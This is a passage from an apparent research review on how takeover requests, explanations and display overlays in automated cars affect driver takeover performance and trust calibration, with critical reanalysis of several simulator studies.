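Much of the added time comes from repeating the message. "Thick fog, take over!" said once lasts about 2 seconds, as long as the request alone said twice. A designer could therefore drop the repeat and add the reason without making the message longer, though a driver who missed it would not get a second chance to hear it. Putting "take over" first would let the driver start responding while the reason follows.

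Some evidence suggests that a brief reason is best. Matsuo and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after either "take over control" or the longer "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians". The longer message also added advice, so its length may not be the only reason it did worse.

An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most at risk. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers probably respond faster when a crash is near, but anyone who needs more than 6 seconds will be late whatever the message contains.

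### Faster takeovers and better ones

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which excludes the driving that follows. Huang and Pitts gave participants either 4 or 7 seconds' warning of roadworks. Participants took over faster with 4 seconds' warning but drove worse afterwards. A designer who judged requests by takeover time alone would therefore prefer to give less warning.

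An explanation can improve driving without speeding up the takeover. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator experiment with 64 drivers, compares a basic interface with an explanatory one at SAE Level 3. The explanatory interface did not significantly shorten takeover time, whether the takeover was planned (p = .295) or unplanned (p = .340). But deviation in steering angle was 58% lower with the explanatory interface, and deviation in the car's sideways speed was 46% lower.

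This looks like the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found. In their data, awareness helped predict when drivers took over but not how sharply they steered. The results may differ because the explanatory interface gave drivers information before and after the takeover as well as during it. A driver who already knows what is coming may not take the wheel any sooner, but may have more attention left for steering. This is a guess, because the dataset's description doesn't include the wording of the messages or the warning time.

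A driver swerving around a truck has to turn the wheel sharply, so steadier steering is not always safer. A better test of safety is whether the driver avoids the hazard without endangering others. Trust and perceived safety also rose, by more than 1.4 standard deviations. The dataset's description tentatively attributes the smoother driving to better-calibrated trust, but gives no measure of calibration.

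Results for other types of interface are similarly mixed. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviewed 25 studies. Most found that more advanced interfaces helped, some found no significant benefit, and a few found harm, possibly from information overload.

### Feeling informed and understanding the car

People can feel better informed without knowing more. Xie and Yuan describe a 2021 experiment by Colley and co-workers on takeover information at four levels of abstraction. Participants gave the displays higher ratings, but abstract information did not improve their scores on an objective test of awareness. In Petersen's experiment, people rated their understanding of the situation significantly higher only when the message included an instruction. "Take control now" gives no information about the situation, but it may have relieved them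 of the need to understand it.

In another experiment, which Matsuo and colleagues summarise, the car explained its takeover requests 14 seconds after making them. Drivers felt they understood the system better, but their trust and acceptance did not change. The experimenters did not check whether the drivers' understanding was correct.

Matsuo and colleagues did check. They also saved the full explanation until the emergency was over, so that it took no time away from the takeover. Their 45 participants, in three groups of 15, rode in a simulated SAE Level 3 car at about 80 km/h. The car could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or visibility under 40 metres, and it requested a takeover 10 seconds before reaching either limit. One group heard only "Take over!", and another also heard the trigger ("Sharp curve" or "Thick fog"). The last group heard the trigger and then, 5 seconds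 after switching the automation back on, the full 10-second explanation.

Many of the drives combined fog with a curve, which made the cause of a takeover request hard to guess. The fog might be thin enough for the car to handle but the curve too sharp, or the reverse. Afterwards, participants judged whether the car could drive itself in each of 13 sets of conditions. The median score was 9 for the group that heard only the request, 12 for the group that also heard the trigger, and 13 for the group that heard the request, the trigger and the explanation. All the differences between groups were significant, even though everyone had read about the car's limits in a manual beforehand.

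The knowledge seems to have affected what people did. In a final drive, the car reached a sharp curve and switched itself off without requesting a takeover. Twelve of the 15 people who had heard explanations took over before it switched off, compared with five who had heard only triggers and four who had heard neither. One person in the explanation group crashed, as did six in the trigger group and apparently seven in the group with the bare request.

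Workload ratings did not differ between the groups, but participants gave only one rating, at the end of a drive in which many had just crashed, so it is a poor measure of the effort of listening to the explanations. Participants also had no non-driving task, which made the curve easier to notice. The 13 test questions repeated the conditions they had just driven through, and the explanations stated both limits, so the scores partly measure how well participants remembered two numbers. The explanation group had heard eight explanations in one session, whereas a driver who meets thick fog twice a year would have much longer to forget them.

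## Transparency when the automation is unreliable

Most of the experiments so far could not test calibration, because the car never made a mistake and its explanations were true. Varying reliability makes this test possible.

Better calibration would appear as an interaction between transparency and reliability, in which more transparency widens the gap in trust between a reliable and an unreliable car. For example, drivers with a plain display might rate their trust at 5 out of 7 in the reliable car and 4.5 in the unreliable one. If a fuller display changes the ratings to 5.5 and 3.5, drivers are distinguishing the two cars better. Ratings of 5.5 and 5 would mean that the display had only raised trust in both cars.

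Earlier research on this, much of it outside driving, gave mixed results. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, summarise a target-recognition experiment in which high transparency gave the best performance when the aid was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable. In other studies they cite, low reliability reduced trust less when the system was transparent. This could mean that people trusted a bad system more than they should have.

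### An agent that is sometimes wrong

Taylor and colleagues put 30 drivers, averaging about 25 years old, in a simulated SAE Level 3 car. A small humanoid robot spoke for the car during two drives of about seven minutes. In the first drive, the robot proactively told the driver what was happening or what to do, and then why, including what the system had recognised and how. In the second, it gave only the "what" and waited for the driver, who could say "more information" up to twice per event.

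Everything the robot told 15 of the drivers was accurate, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other 15 was wrong. Reliability here means the accuracy of the robot's statements, not how well the car drove. If a driver ignored a takeover request, the car avoided the obstacle by itself.

The SAT model was written for situations in which a truthful display reveals a machine's weaknesses. Here, however, the explanation itself was faulty, and drivers could discover this only by checking it against the road.

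| Measure | Reliable or unreliable agent | Proactive or on-demand agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with takeover requests | Lower with the unreliable agent in the on-demand drive (p = .035), no difference in the proactive drive (p = .63) | Not compared directly |
| Takeover time | 1.54 s if reliable, 2.45 s if unreliable (p = .037) | No difference (p = .91) |
| Self-rated trust | No significant difference (p = .17) | No significant difference (p = .71) |
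| Workload | No significant difference | More effort with the on-demand agent (p = .05), overall workload unchanged |
| Steering after takeover | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Reliability and agent type interacted significantly only for top speed after a takeover (p = .032). With the unreliable agent, drivers' top speed was about 5 km/h higher when the agent had given its reasons without being asked. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the explanations made these drivers overconfident. They may be right, but they tested several measures of speed and steering, so one significant result could be due to chance.

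On the questionnaire, drivers did not trust bad information significantly less than good information with either agent. This is weak evidence that reliability had no effect, because an experiment with 15 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. The errors may also have been easy to miss, since drivers with the unreliable agent still tended to agree that the system was accurate, rating it 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in the other group.

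### Nine refusals

Taylor and colleagues used compliance with takeover requests as their measure of behavioural trust. Because drivers complied with the unreliable agent less often only when it waited to be asked, they concluded that volunteering explanations had kept trust too high. But drivers complied with 231 of 240 requests, so this conclusion rests on nine refusals. The published test statistics fit the following split, with nobody refusing more than once per drive:

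| Drivers who refused a request (of 15) | Proactive agent | On-demand agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 | 0 |
| Unreliable | 3 | 4 |

The number of refusals barely changed between drives in the group with the unreliable agent. The contrast between the two drives comes mostly from the other group, where refusals fell from two to none. Every driver had the on-demand agent second, so practice could explain that drop. The difference between the groups in the second drive, four refusals versus none, is also doubtful, because the published p-value uses an approximation that works poorly with so few refusals. An exact test gives a p-value of about .10.

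It is also unclear whether a driver who ignores a takeover request trusts the automation. Ignoring the request leaves the automation in control, which normally counts as reliance, but the driver may do this because they trust the car or because they disbelieve the agent. The SAT report's decision table does not resolve this, since it covers people accepting or overriding the automation's actions. A driver who has just heard the agent misdescribe the road arguably has more reason to take the wheel.

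Takeover time is easier to interpret. Drivers with the unreliable agent took 0.9 seconds longer, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that these drivers were checking the road before acting. If so, they had learned to rely less on the agent's information, which is a form of calibration. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres during that delay.

Another weakness of the comparison between agents is that the on-demand agent rarely explained anything to most drivers. Nine of the 30 never asked for more information, and only three asked about more than four events, so the on-demand agent's unreliable version had fewer chances to mislead them. Eighteen drivers preferred the proactive agent. Some of the others found it distracting or thought its explanations were obvious.

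### Related experiments at Virginia Tech

*The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance* (Zang, 2023) reports two experiments comparing how an agent explains and how much it explains.

The first, which also appeared as *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (2022), had nearly the same design as the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. It recruited 27 young drivers and analysed data from 25 of them. The unreliable agent's information was 60% accurate. The experimenters paused the drives to ask SAGAT questions.

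Reliability again had no significant effect on self-rated trust or compliance. Drivers obeyed all requests from the unreliable proactive agent and 84% of those from the reliable one, but the interaction was not significant (p = .08). Together, the two experiments give no consistent evidence that explanations make people obey an unreliable agent too readily.

Drivers who received unreliable information reported more effort (41 against 26 out of 100) and scored lower on the perception questions (0.64 against 0.81). The paper suggests that conflicts between what the agent said and what drivers saw on the road used up attention. Some drivers may also have believed the agent and repeated its errors in their answers, which would be a sign of misplaced trust that the questionnaire did not detect.

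In the second experiment, Zang gave 53 people one of three amounts of information, called T1, T2 and T3, and had each person drive with both a reliable and an unreliable agent. Drivers with T2 had higher cognitive trust (trust based on judging the agent's competence), lower workload and better awareness, but only when the agent was reliable. Of these agent experiments, this one comes closest to the pattern expected if more information helps people calibrate their trust. However, it shows only that the trust benefit disappeared when the agent was unreliable, not that drivers given more information trusted that agent less than drivers given less.

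Drivers in this experiment took over more slowly with the reliable agent, the opposite of what Taylor and colleagues found. Both results make sense in hindsight, because trusting the agent may lead a driver to act without checking, or to feel safe enough to listen to the whole message before acting. Takeover time alone is therefore a poor measure of trust.

### Wrong explanations for the same driving

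A larger experiment found that people do penalise false explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) had 232 people judge simulated drives in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with its explanations and less confident in its ability. People also rated its driving lower, although the driving was identical. These effects were stronger when the errors were more serious or the situation had more potential for harm.

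Whether that loss of trust is justified depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the software that steers the car also writes them, a car that calls a cyclist a signpost may also drive as if the cyclist were one, and people should trust it less. If a separate program writes them afterwards, the error may reveal little about the driving. Passengers usually can't know which program wrote the explanation.

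Experiments since 2025 have mostly studied reliability alongside factors other than transparency. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, tested 60 people with a car that recognised road events 93%, 80% or 60% of the time, and distinguished false alarms from misses. That distinction would help in interpreting refusals, because false alarms give drivers a reason to ignore warnings, while misses give them a reason not to rely on the absence of a warning. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) comes closer to transparency because it also varies how the car's reliability is framed.

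In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues tested combinations of transparency and reliability in automated driving, but their drivers were simulated too. The simulated drivers' trust fell three times faster after errors than it rose after corrections. Real drivers may behave differently, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such combinations with real drivers in a car.

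### Explaining malfunctions before the drive

Drivers can also learn about a car's weaknesses before setting off. Two German simulator experiments, published in 2020, measured people's trust during their first drives in a car that could overtake by itself on a motorway. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while the car drove, and rated their trust out of 7 after each of seven overtakes.

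A takeover request lowered average trust from 5.5 to 5.3, but trust returned to 5.5 after the next overtake. Later, the car malfunctioned for 16 of the participants. It alerted them, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 after one more successful overtake. By the seventh overtake, they trusted the car about as much as people whose car had never malfunctioned. A second takeover request then lowered trust in both groups, and it had not recovered by the final rating.

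The second experiment, with 47 people, removed the takeover requests and varied what participants learned beforehand. Half heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. The others heard that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also got a detailed description of the safe mode and experienced a malfunction during practice.

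| Average trust (1 to 7) | Start of drive | Before the malfunction | Just after | One overtake later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little information, malfunction | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Detailed information, malfunction | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Little information, no malfunction | 5.66 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Detailed information, no malfunction | 5.13 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

After the malfunction, trust dropped by 0.47 points among people with little information and by 0.08 among those with detailed information. The dip and recovery were significant only in the first group, but a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. A direct comparison, calculated from the published averages and test statistics, gives a p-value of about .14.

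Practising a malfunction may also have helped, separately from the explanation. The first experiment offers some evidence against this, because its participants had practised a malfunction without hearing why it happened, and their trust still dipped.

### A similar test at SAE Level 2

*Impacts of System Transparency and System Failure on Driver Trust* (Lee, Abe and colleagues, 2020) found that detailed information made no significant difference to how drivers' trust changed after a failure. Lee's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Its 56 drivers, aged 19 to 75, used a simulated Level 2 car. All knew it would sometimes hand back control. Half also learned about specific causes, such as heavy fog or a broken sensor, and saw the warning they would get.

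In the third of four drives, the car's automation switched off on a curve after giving five seconds' notice. For half the drivers, the cause was sudden fog, a system limit; for the others, it was a malfunction in clear weather. The automation worked flawlessly in the fourth drive.

| Average change in trust (0 to 100 scale) | After the failure | After the flawless drive |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed information, limit | −1.2 | +2.5 |
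| Detailed information, malfunction | −3.0 | +8.8 |
| General information, limit | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| General information, malfunction | −4.2 | +7.3 |

Trust fell by about 2 points with detailed information and 5 without it. The direction matches the German result, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .21, calculated from the published averages). Lee and colleagues also report that malfunctions lowered trust and limits did not. In the thesis, trust fell by an average of about 3.6 points in both cases, so that distinction seems doubtful.

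The recovery in trust is more striking than the drop. All four groups ended up trusting the car at least as much as before it failed. Among drivers who had detailed information and saw the car malfunction on a clear day, trust after one good drive was almost 6 points higher than before the failure, a significant increase.

### Is it good calibration if trust doesn't dip?

The argument for advance information is that drivers learn little from a failure they already expect. Suppose the information is equivalent to seeing 100 overtakes with 5 malfunctions, so the driver expects a failure rate of 5%. After three good overtakes and one malfunction, the estimate rises to 6 in 104, or 5.8%. An uninformed driver might start with the equivalent of 0.1 malfunctions in 10 overtakes, or 1%, and the same four overtakes would raise that estimate to 7.9%. The malfunction should therefore lower the uninformed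 driver's trust but hardly change the informed driver's.

This argument holds only if informed drivers trusted the car less from the start, and the German experiment found no clear sign of that. At the start of the drive, trust ratings averaged 5.19 among people with detailed information and 5.33 among the others, a non-significant difference. The experiment was small enough to miss a real reduction of up to about 0.7 points. The information also showed people that a malfunction would end in a safe stop, and this reassurance could have offset the bad news.

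Lee cites an experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which describing critical situations in advance lowered people's initial trust in driving automation. Lee also cites work by Victor and co-workers in which detailed descriptions of a system led to excessive trust. The effect of such descriptions probably depends on whether people remember the system's limits or its sophistication.

However, explanations can lead drivers to excuse failures that should lower their trust. A driver who knows that white trucks cause sensor errors may blame a truck for a malfunction caused by a failing sensor. Even with a correct explanation, an owner should trust a car less if it stops on the hard shoulder three times in a week. Participants in the German experiment experienced only one malfunction during the main drive, with mild consequences, so the experiment could not show whether informed drivers would notice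 that failures were becoming too frequent.

The evidence better supports the claim that transparency maintains trust than the claim that it makes trust more accurate. Maintaining trust may still be useful, because a driver who abandons a good system after one safe stop loses its benefits. To test calibration, an experimenter could tell all participants that malfunctions are rare, make them frequent for half, and see whether drivers given transparency information still lower their trust when malfunctions are frequent.

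### Flagging limits during the drive

Manser, Campbell and colleagues, in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, tested telling drivers about the car's limits as they arose. Each of the 48 participants took two simulated drives with an SAE Level 3 system and two with a more capable Level 4 system. For half the participants, an icon on the instrument panel stayed green while the automation was on. For the other half, the icon turned yellow and flashed, with two beeps, when the car encountered a difficulty such as faded lane markings or a motorcycle ahead. The Level 4 car handled these situations, but the Level 3 car weaved in its lane or followed too closely.

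The messages had no measurable effect on trust (p = .97) or on how well people understood the car (p = .96). The car's behaviour did affect trust, which fell by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale between the first and second Level 3 drives and ended 0.37 points below trust in the Level 4 system. Drivers seem to have learned that the Level 3 system performed poorly from the car's weaving rather than from the icon.

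The icon was unlikely to help participants distinguish the two systems, because it turned yellow in the same situations for both. With the Level 4 car, it warned of problems that never occurred. The trust questionnaire also measured very general opinions, such as whether highly automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, which a yellow icon in one simulated car is unlikely to change.

The second Level 3 drive also included a more serious failure, in which the car went straight on at a curve until the driver took over. Drivers with the fuller display got a takeover request, while the others heard no sound and their icon stayed green. The final analysis kept no interaction between display and drive, so trust apparently fell by a similar amount whether or not the car had warned them.

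## Displays that expose a failure without an alarm

Half the drivers in Manser's experiment had an icon that stayed green while the car went straight on at a curve. A real car that failed silently would give its driver the same false reassurance, because it can't warn of a hazard it hasn't detected. In Florida in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry turning across the car's path and gave no alert, and the driver died. Chen and colleagues call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it.

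One remedy is to continuously show the driver what the car has detected and where it plans to go. The driver can then notice when this doesn't match the road, even if the car has not detected the failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two such overlays, separately and together, in a simulated SAE Level 2 car that failed six times without an alarm.

### What a missing box or a bad path reveals

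In the truck scene, the two overlays would look like this:

| Overlay | The car has detected the truck | The car has missed the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around detected objects | The truck has a box | The truck has no box, though other vehicles do |
| Planned path | The line curves into the next lane or stops short | The line runs straight through the truck |
| Both | The line goes around a boxed truck | The line goes through an unboxed truck |

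With either overlay, the driver still has to see the truck. A path that runs into the truck at least draws the driver's eyes to it, whereas boxes draw them to the other vehicles.

The overlays also expose different failures. A missing box shows that the car has not detected something, while a planned path through a pedestrian shows that the car is going to hit them, whether it failed to detect them or detected them and planned badly. Neither overlay shows a control fault, in which the car plans a safe path but doesn't follow it. Wang and colleagues left control faults out of their experiment.

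An online experiment with 394 Australian drivers, published in 2023, shows why the type of failure matters. Participants looked at photos of traffic with a planned path drawn on the road and decided whether a human needed to intervene. They were right 87% of the time, and adding boxes around road users made no difference. But the boxes were the same whether or not the path was safe, so even a road user the car was about to hit could have one. The experiment therefore could not test whether people notice a missing box.

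The boxes and the planned path that Wang and colleagues compared are both mainly SAT 1 overlays, because the SAT model puts current plans in SAT 1 along with perception. Wang and colleagues associate the boxes with perception and the path with projection, which might suggest a comparison of SAT 1 with SAT 3. The path has some SAT 3 content, since it shows where the car should be in 3 to 5 seconds, but it doesn't predict what will happen when the car gets there.

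Omitting the car's reasons and predictions is an advantage in silent failures, because they would only repeat the car's error. A display that shows only the path leaves the driver, who can see the truck, to predict what will happen.

### Six failures in a motion simulator

Wang and colleagues divided 48 experienced drivers, aged 23 to 42 and familiar with driver assistance, into four groups of 12. One group saw no overlay, one saw boxes, one saw the planned path, and one saw both boxes and the path. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. The simulator had a moving base and a wide curved view of a city.

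In three of the six events, the hazard was visible from the start: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, cross-traffic approached from behind trees and fences, one pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board, and another stepped out from behind a parked car. Participants had practised one silent failure beforehand, so they knew the car could fail without warning.

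Participants watched a recorded drive that they could interrupt but not steer. If they turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past 10% of its travel, the simulator paused and skipped the rest of the event. They then rated their situation awareness on the SART questionnaire, as well as their trust and how safe they felt.

| Compared with no overlay | Self-rated awareness | Trust |
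|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.61 | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | +15.5 |
| Both | No significant difference | +20.8 |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7. They were 0.45 points higher with boxes alone than with the combined display. Trust ratings averaged 45.7 and ranged from 0 to 91.

These differences may be less certain than they look. Unlike the analysis of the Tongji console experiment, Wang and colleagues' model allows for repeated ratings from the same person, but the published standard errors are close to what independent ratings would give. They imply that one person's ratings after different events correlated at less than about 0.1. That is surprisingly low, since some people are generally more trusting than others. If the real correlation was 0.5, the trust gain with the combined display would be borderline significant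 and the other three differences would not be significant.

The lower awareness with the combined display is the opposite of what its design was meant to achieve, since seeing both overlays should make it easier to see that a path runs through an unboxed pedestrian. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra graphics caused overload, but they did not measure workload. SART scores normally fall as a situation demands more attention, so a busier windshield could also have lowered the ratings without making people miss anything. Awareness was still about 0.16 points higher with the combined display than with no overlay.

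### What counted as a successful takeover

Drivers took over in about 85% of events, and this rate did not differ significantly between displays (p = .2). Conditions outside the car mattered much more. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher when the hazard was visible from the start. Drivers also took over 0.6 seconds earlier by day and 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start.

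The overlays may have helped drivers little when the hazard was hidden. Even a perfect system can't put a box around a pedestrian it can't see, so drivers can't learn anything from a missing box until the pedestrian steps out. A path past a parked car also looks normal. These events partly tested whether drivers expect trouble near parked cars and blind corners.

The study also defined "success" loosely. Any steering or braking during the event counted, and the simulator then skipped the outcome. The average driver acted with 1.1 seconds to spare. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 15 metres in that time, and it needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road. A driver who had only just touched the pedal might still have hit the pedestrian.

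Wang and colleagues classed takeovers outside the events as errors, but their results don't compare the number of errors across displays. Readers therefore can't calculate how well each group distinguished failures from normal driving.

The number of events is also unclear. Forty-eight people with six events each should give 288 events, but the paper's summary table covers 218, with no explanation for the difference. The test statistics for the ratings are consistent with about 288.

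The paper also contradicts itself about the night drives. In its results, awareness was 0.25 points lower at night, but its discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" in which awareness was higher. The drop is more believable, because drivers also took over later and less often at night. They were more likely to tense their muscles in preparation for steering or braking, so they may have been more on edge, but that did not make up for the poorer visibility.

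### Did awareness lead to the takeovers?

Although takeovers did not differ significantly between displays, Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness. Their conclusion is based on a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a display's effect that comes through awareness from the rest.

People who saw boxes scored 0.840 higher on awareness than people with no overlay. Among people with the same display, each extra point of awareness was associated with an increase of 0.512 in the tendency to take over. Multiplying the two gives the boxes' indirect effect on that tendency through awareness, 0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43.

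The tendency to take over is a statistical construct that represents a driver's assumed readiness to act. In the model, a driver takes over once this readiness passes a threshold. Readiness is measured roughly in standard deviations, so if a group with no overlay took over in 80% of events, a shift of 0.43 would raise that to about 90%.

The direct effect is the difference that remains between people with equal awareness. The paper does not list the total effect, which is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

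| Compared with no overlay | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on takeovers | Direct effect on takeovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.840 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant, and none of the direct effects are. Wang and colleagues describe this as consistent with full mediation, in which the displays had an effect only through awareness.

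The planned path is a counterexample to that reading. Its indirect effect is significant, but an equally large direct effect in the opposite direction cancels it, so the model's best estimate is that drivers shown the path took over no more often than drivers shown nothing. The estimates of the direct effects are also very imprecise. For boxes, the 95% interval runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so their direct effect could be larger than the indirect one, in either direction.

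Only the boxes had a significant indirect effect on how early drivers took over, but the combined display had the largest total effect, at 0.45 compared with 0.30 for the boxes. If the combined display did reduce awareness through overload, there is no sign that this delayed takeovers.

The calculation also uses the same figure, 0.512, for the link between awareness and takeovers for every display. In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues found that the strength of this link varied by display (p = .03). If it does, multiplying each display's effect on awareness by 0.512 is not justified.

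A more basic problem is that participants rated their awareness after they had taken over or the event had ended. Suppose two drivers notice a pedestrian at the same moment, but one brakes in time and the other hesitates too long. The first will probably rate their awareness higher. Awareness would then appear to predict success, even though success had raised the rating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings.

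Even if drivers had rated their awareness before taking over, there would be doubt about whether awareness made them take over sooner. The experimenters controlled which display each driver saw, but not how aware the driver was. A driver who is rested, skilled or confident may both report more awareness and take over sooner. With only 12 people per display, a few such drivers in one group could shift its average. Wang and colleagues calculated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

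The brain recordings could in principle help because they were made during the event. People who reported more awareness had lower alpha power over the back of the head, a common sign of visual attention. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than hindsight. But the model explained only about 5% of the variation in alpha power, the display had no significant effect on it, and the path models that linked displays to brain activity through awareness fitted the data poorly.

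Awareness may still help drivers take over. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies in various fields, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. A better test in a car would ask drivers SAGAT-style questions before they could act, including whether the car had detected the hazard. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which covers 14 earlier reviews, found that this kind of questioning has the most extensive evidence of validity.

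### More trust in a car that keeps failing

People who could see the car's planned path trusted it more than people who couldn't, even though the car failed in all six events. This looks like miscalibrated trust. A smooth green line may make the car look competent even when the line leads into a pedestrian.

On a more favourable reading, participants were rating the car and its display together. A car is safer to supervise when its failures are visible, so it arguably deserves more trust, but only if the display helps people catch those failures. The estimates above suggest that the path did not.

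Trust was also moderate in absolute terms. Given the overall average of 45.7, it was probably somewhere in the 30s with no overlay and in the 50s with the combined display, assuming the boxes added between 0 and 15 points. It is hard to say whether a rating in the 50s is too high for this car. Between events, the car drove properly and the path went around obstacles, which participants may have had in mind. In the German overtaking experiments, one good manoeuvre was enough to restore trust after a malfunction. Participants who took over also saw no consequences of the failures, because the simulator skipped ahead.

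The Australian photo experiment suggests that drivers can use a displayed path to calibrate their trust. Participants rated their trust at 5.46 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.24 when it wasn't. However, the experimenters had just shown them examples of safe and unsafe paths, and one of the trust questions asked whether they trusted the vehicle "to avoid an unsafe manoeuvre ahead", which is close to asking whether they had understood the picture. Participants could also look at the picture for as long as they liked, and they made more mistakes when the path was unsafe, which is when mistakes are more dangerous.

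The two results may both be right, because the studies made different comparisons. The photo experiment compared safe and unsafe plans shown with the same display. Wang and colleagues compared different displays, but only during failures. A test of calibration would need to make both comparisons by testing drivers with and without the path in matched events, some of which the car handles well and some badly.

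### Trajectory pointers after 20 minutes of good driving

The strongest evidence that showing drivers a car's planned path can prompt them to intervene comes from an experiment by Ono et al. (2019) in a Toyota motion simulator. Forty-eight people recruited within the company rode in a self-steering car on a simulated urban expressway. They had to keep their hands off the wheel, watch the traffic, and take over if necessary.

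One group had a head-up display with three stacked markers that constantly showed where in its lane the car would be in 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The other group saw an arrow only when the car was about to change its path. For about 20 minutes, the car overtook slower vehicles and avoided an object on the road. It then failed to detect another object directly ahead. The markers stayed in a straight line, and no arrow appeared.

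| | Constant markers | Arrow for changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the object | 19 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Average time left when drivers gripped the wheel | 4.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Average time left when drivers started steering | 3.1 s | 2.0 s |

All three differences are significant, and the difference in avoidance remains significant under an exact test suited to small groups (p ≈ .017). The outcome was whether the car hit the undetected object. Each driver met only one such object, so no driver is counted twice.

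Both displays also showed a yellow triangle when the car detected an object, about 8 seconds before reaching it, so both groups could have noticed that the triangle was missing. The drivers with markers still intervened about a second earlier, which suggests that a continuously visible plan is easier to act on than the absence of a symbol. Ono and co-workers propose that the markers gave drivers a sense of agency, a feeling of being responsible for what the car did, but did not measure this.

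The markers cut the collision rate from 43% with the arrow to 10%, a reduction of about 78%. The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver Interventions* (2024) summarises the result as a 56 to 90% reduction in collisions, but those figures are the shares of drivers who avoided the object with each display. Nobody drove without a display, so the reduction compared with having none is unknown.

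Drivers' expectations are probably part of why a planned path helped so clearly here and not in Wang's experiment. Wang's drivers practised a silent failure and then met six more, so they had good reason to watch for trouble whatever their display showed. Ono's drivers knew the system was limited but had just watched it work for 20 minutes, which is closer to ordinary driving and left more room for a display to help. The object in Ono's experiment was also not hidden behind anything that would have made the driver wary, and failing to avoid it had a clear consequence. Wang's groups were also smaller.

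Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2022), in *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, had 52 people supervise a partially automated car in a simulated city. Each driver faced one steering malfunction and one speed-control malfunction, without a takeover request. Drivers with an augmented-reality display took over sooner and crashed less often than drivers with a basic display, and their workload was no higher. They also trusted the system more, as in Wang's experiment, but here higher trust came with fewer crashes. Many drivers crashed with either display, so the researchers stressed that partially automated cars in cities need an additional fallback.

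All of these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and an overlay can't help a driver who is looking at a phone. In Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues' *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), even an auditory memory task, which left people's eyes free, slowed their response to silent steering failures.

On a real road, a missing box would also be a much less reliable sign of danger than it was in the simulator. If a driver passes 300 road users an hour and the car fails to box 1% of them, three boxes will be missing each hour, nearly all for people who never come near the car's path. A driver who checks each one and finds no danger may soon stop checking. In a video study in which 50 people repeatedly watched recorded commutes, participants had mixed reactions to the overlays' inconsistent pedestrian detection and asked to see the car's intended path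 as well. A displayed path that runs into someone should be rarer and more worrying than a missing box, provided that the line stays steady and shows when the car intends to brake.

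## Light, vibration and adaptive displays as ways to limit visual load

Drivers must look at the road to use a windshield overlay and away from it to use a console screen. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 56 metres during a two-second glance at the console. Each added SAT level gives the driver more to read in that time, and on the Tongji console, the display with all three levels tended to get the highest workload ratings. Windshield graphics require a shorter eye movement but add clutter.

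The usual explanation is Christopher Wickens's Multiple Resource Theory, which holds that tasks interfere more when they use the same sense, so a driver reading a message has less visual attention for traffic. Kunze, in a doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, found that showing drivers the automation's uncertainty improved trust calibration and awareness, but that a visual display lessened the benefit. Krüger and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling Uncertain*, describe one such display by Kunze and co-workers, a pulsing heartbeat graph that sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the car became less reliable. Drivers monitored it more often and took over better, but the display also held too much of their attention.

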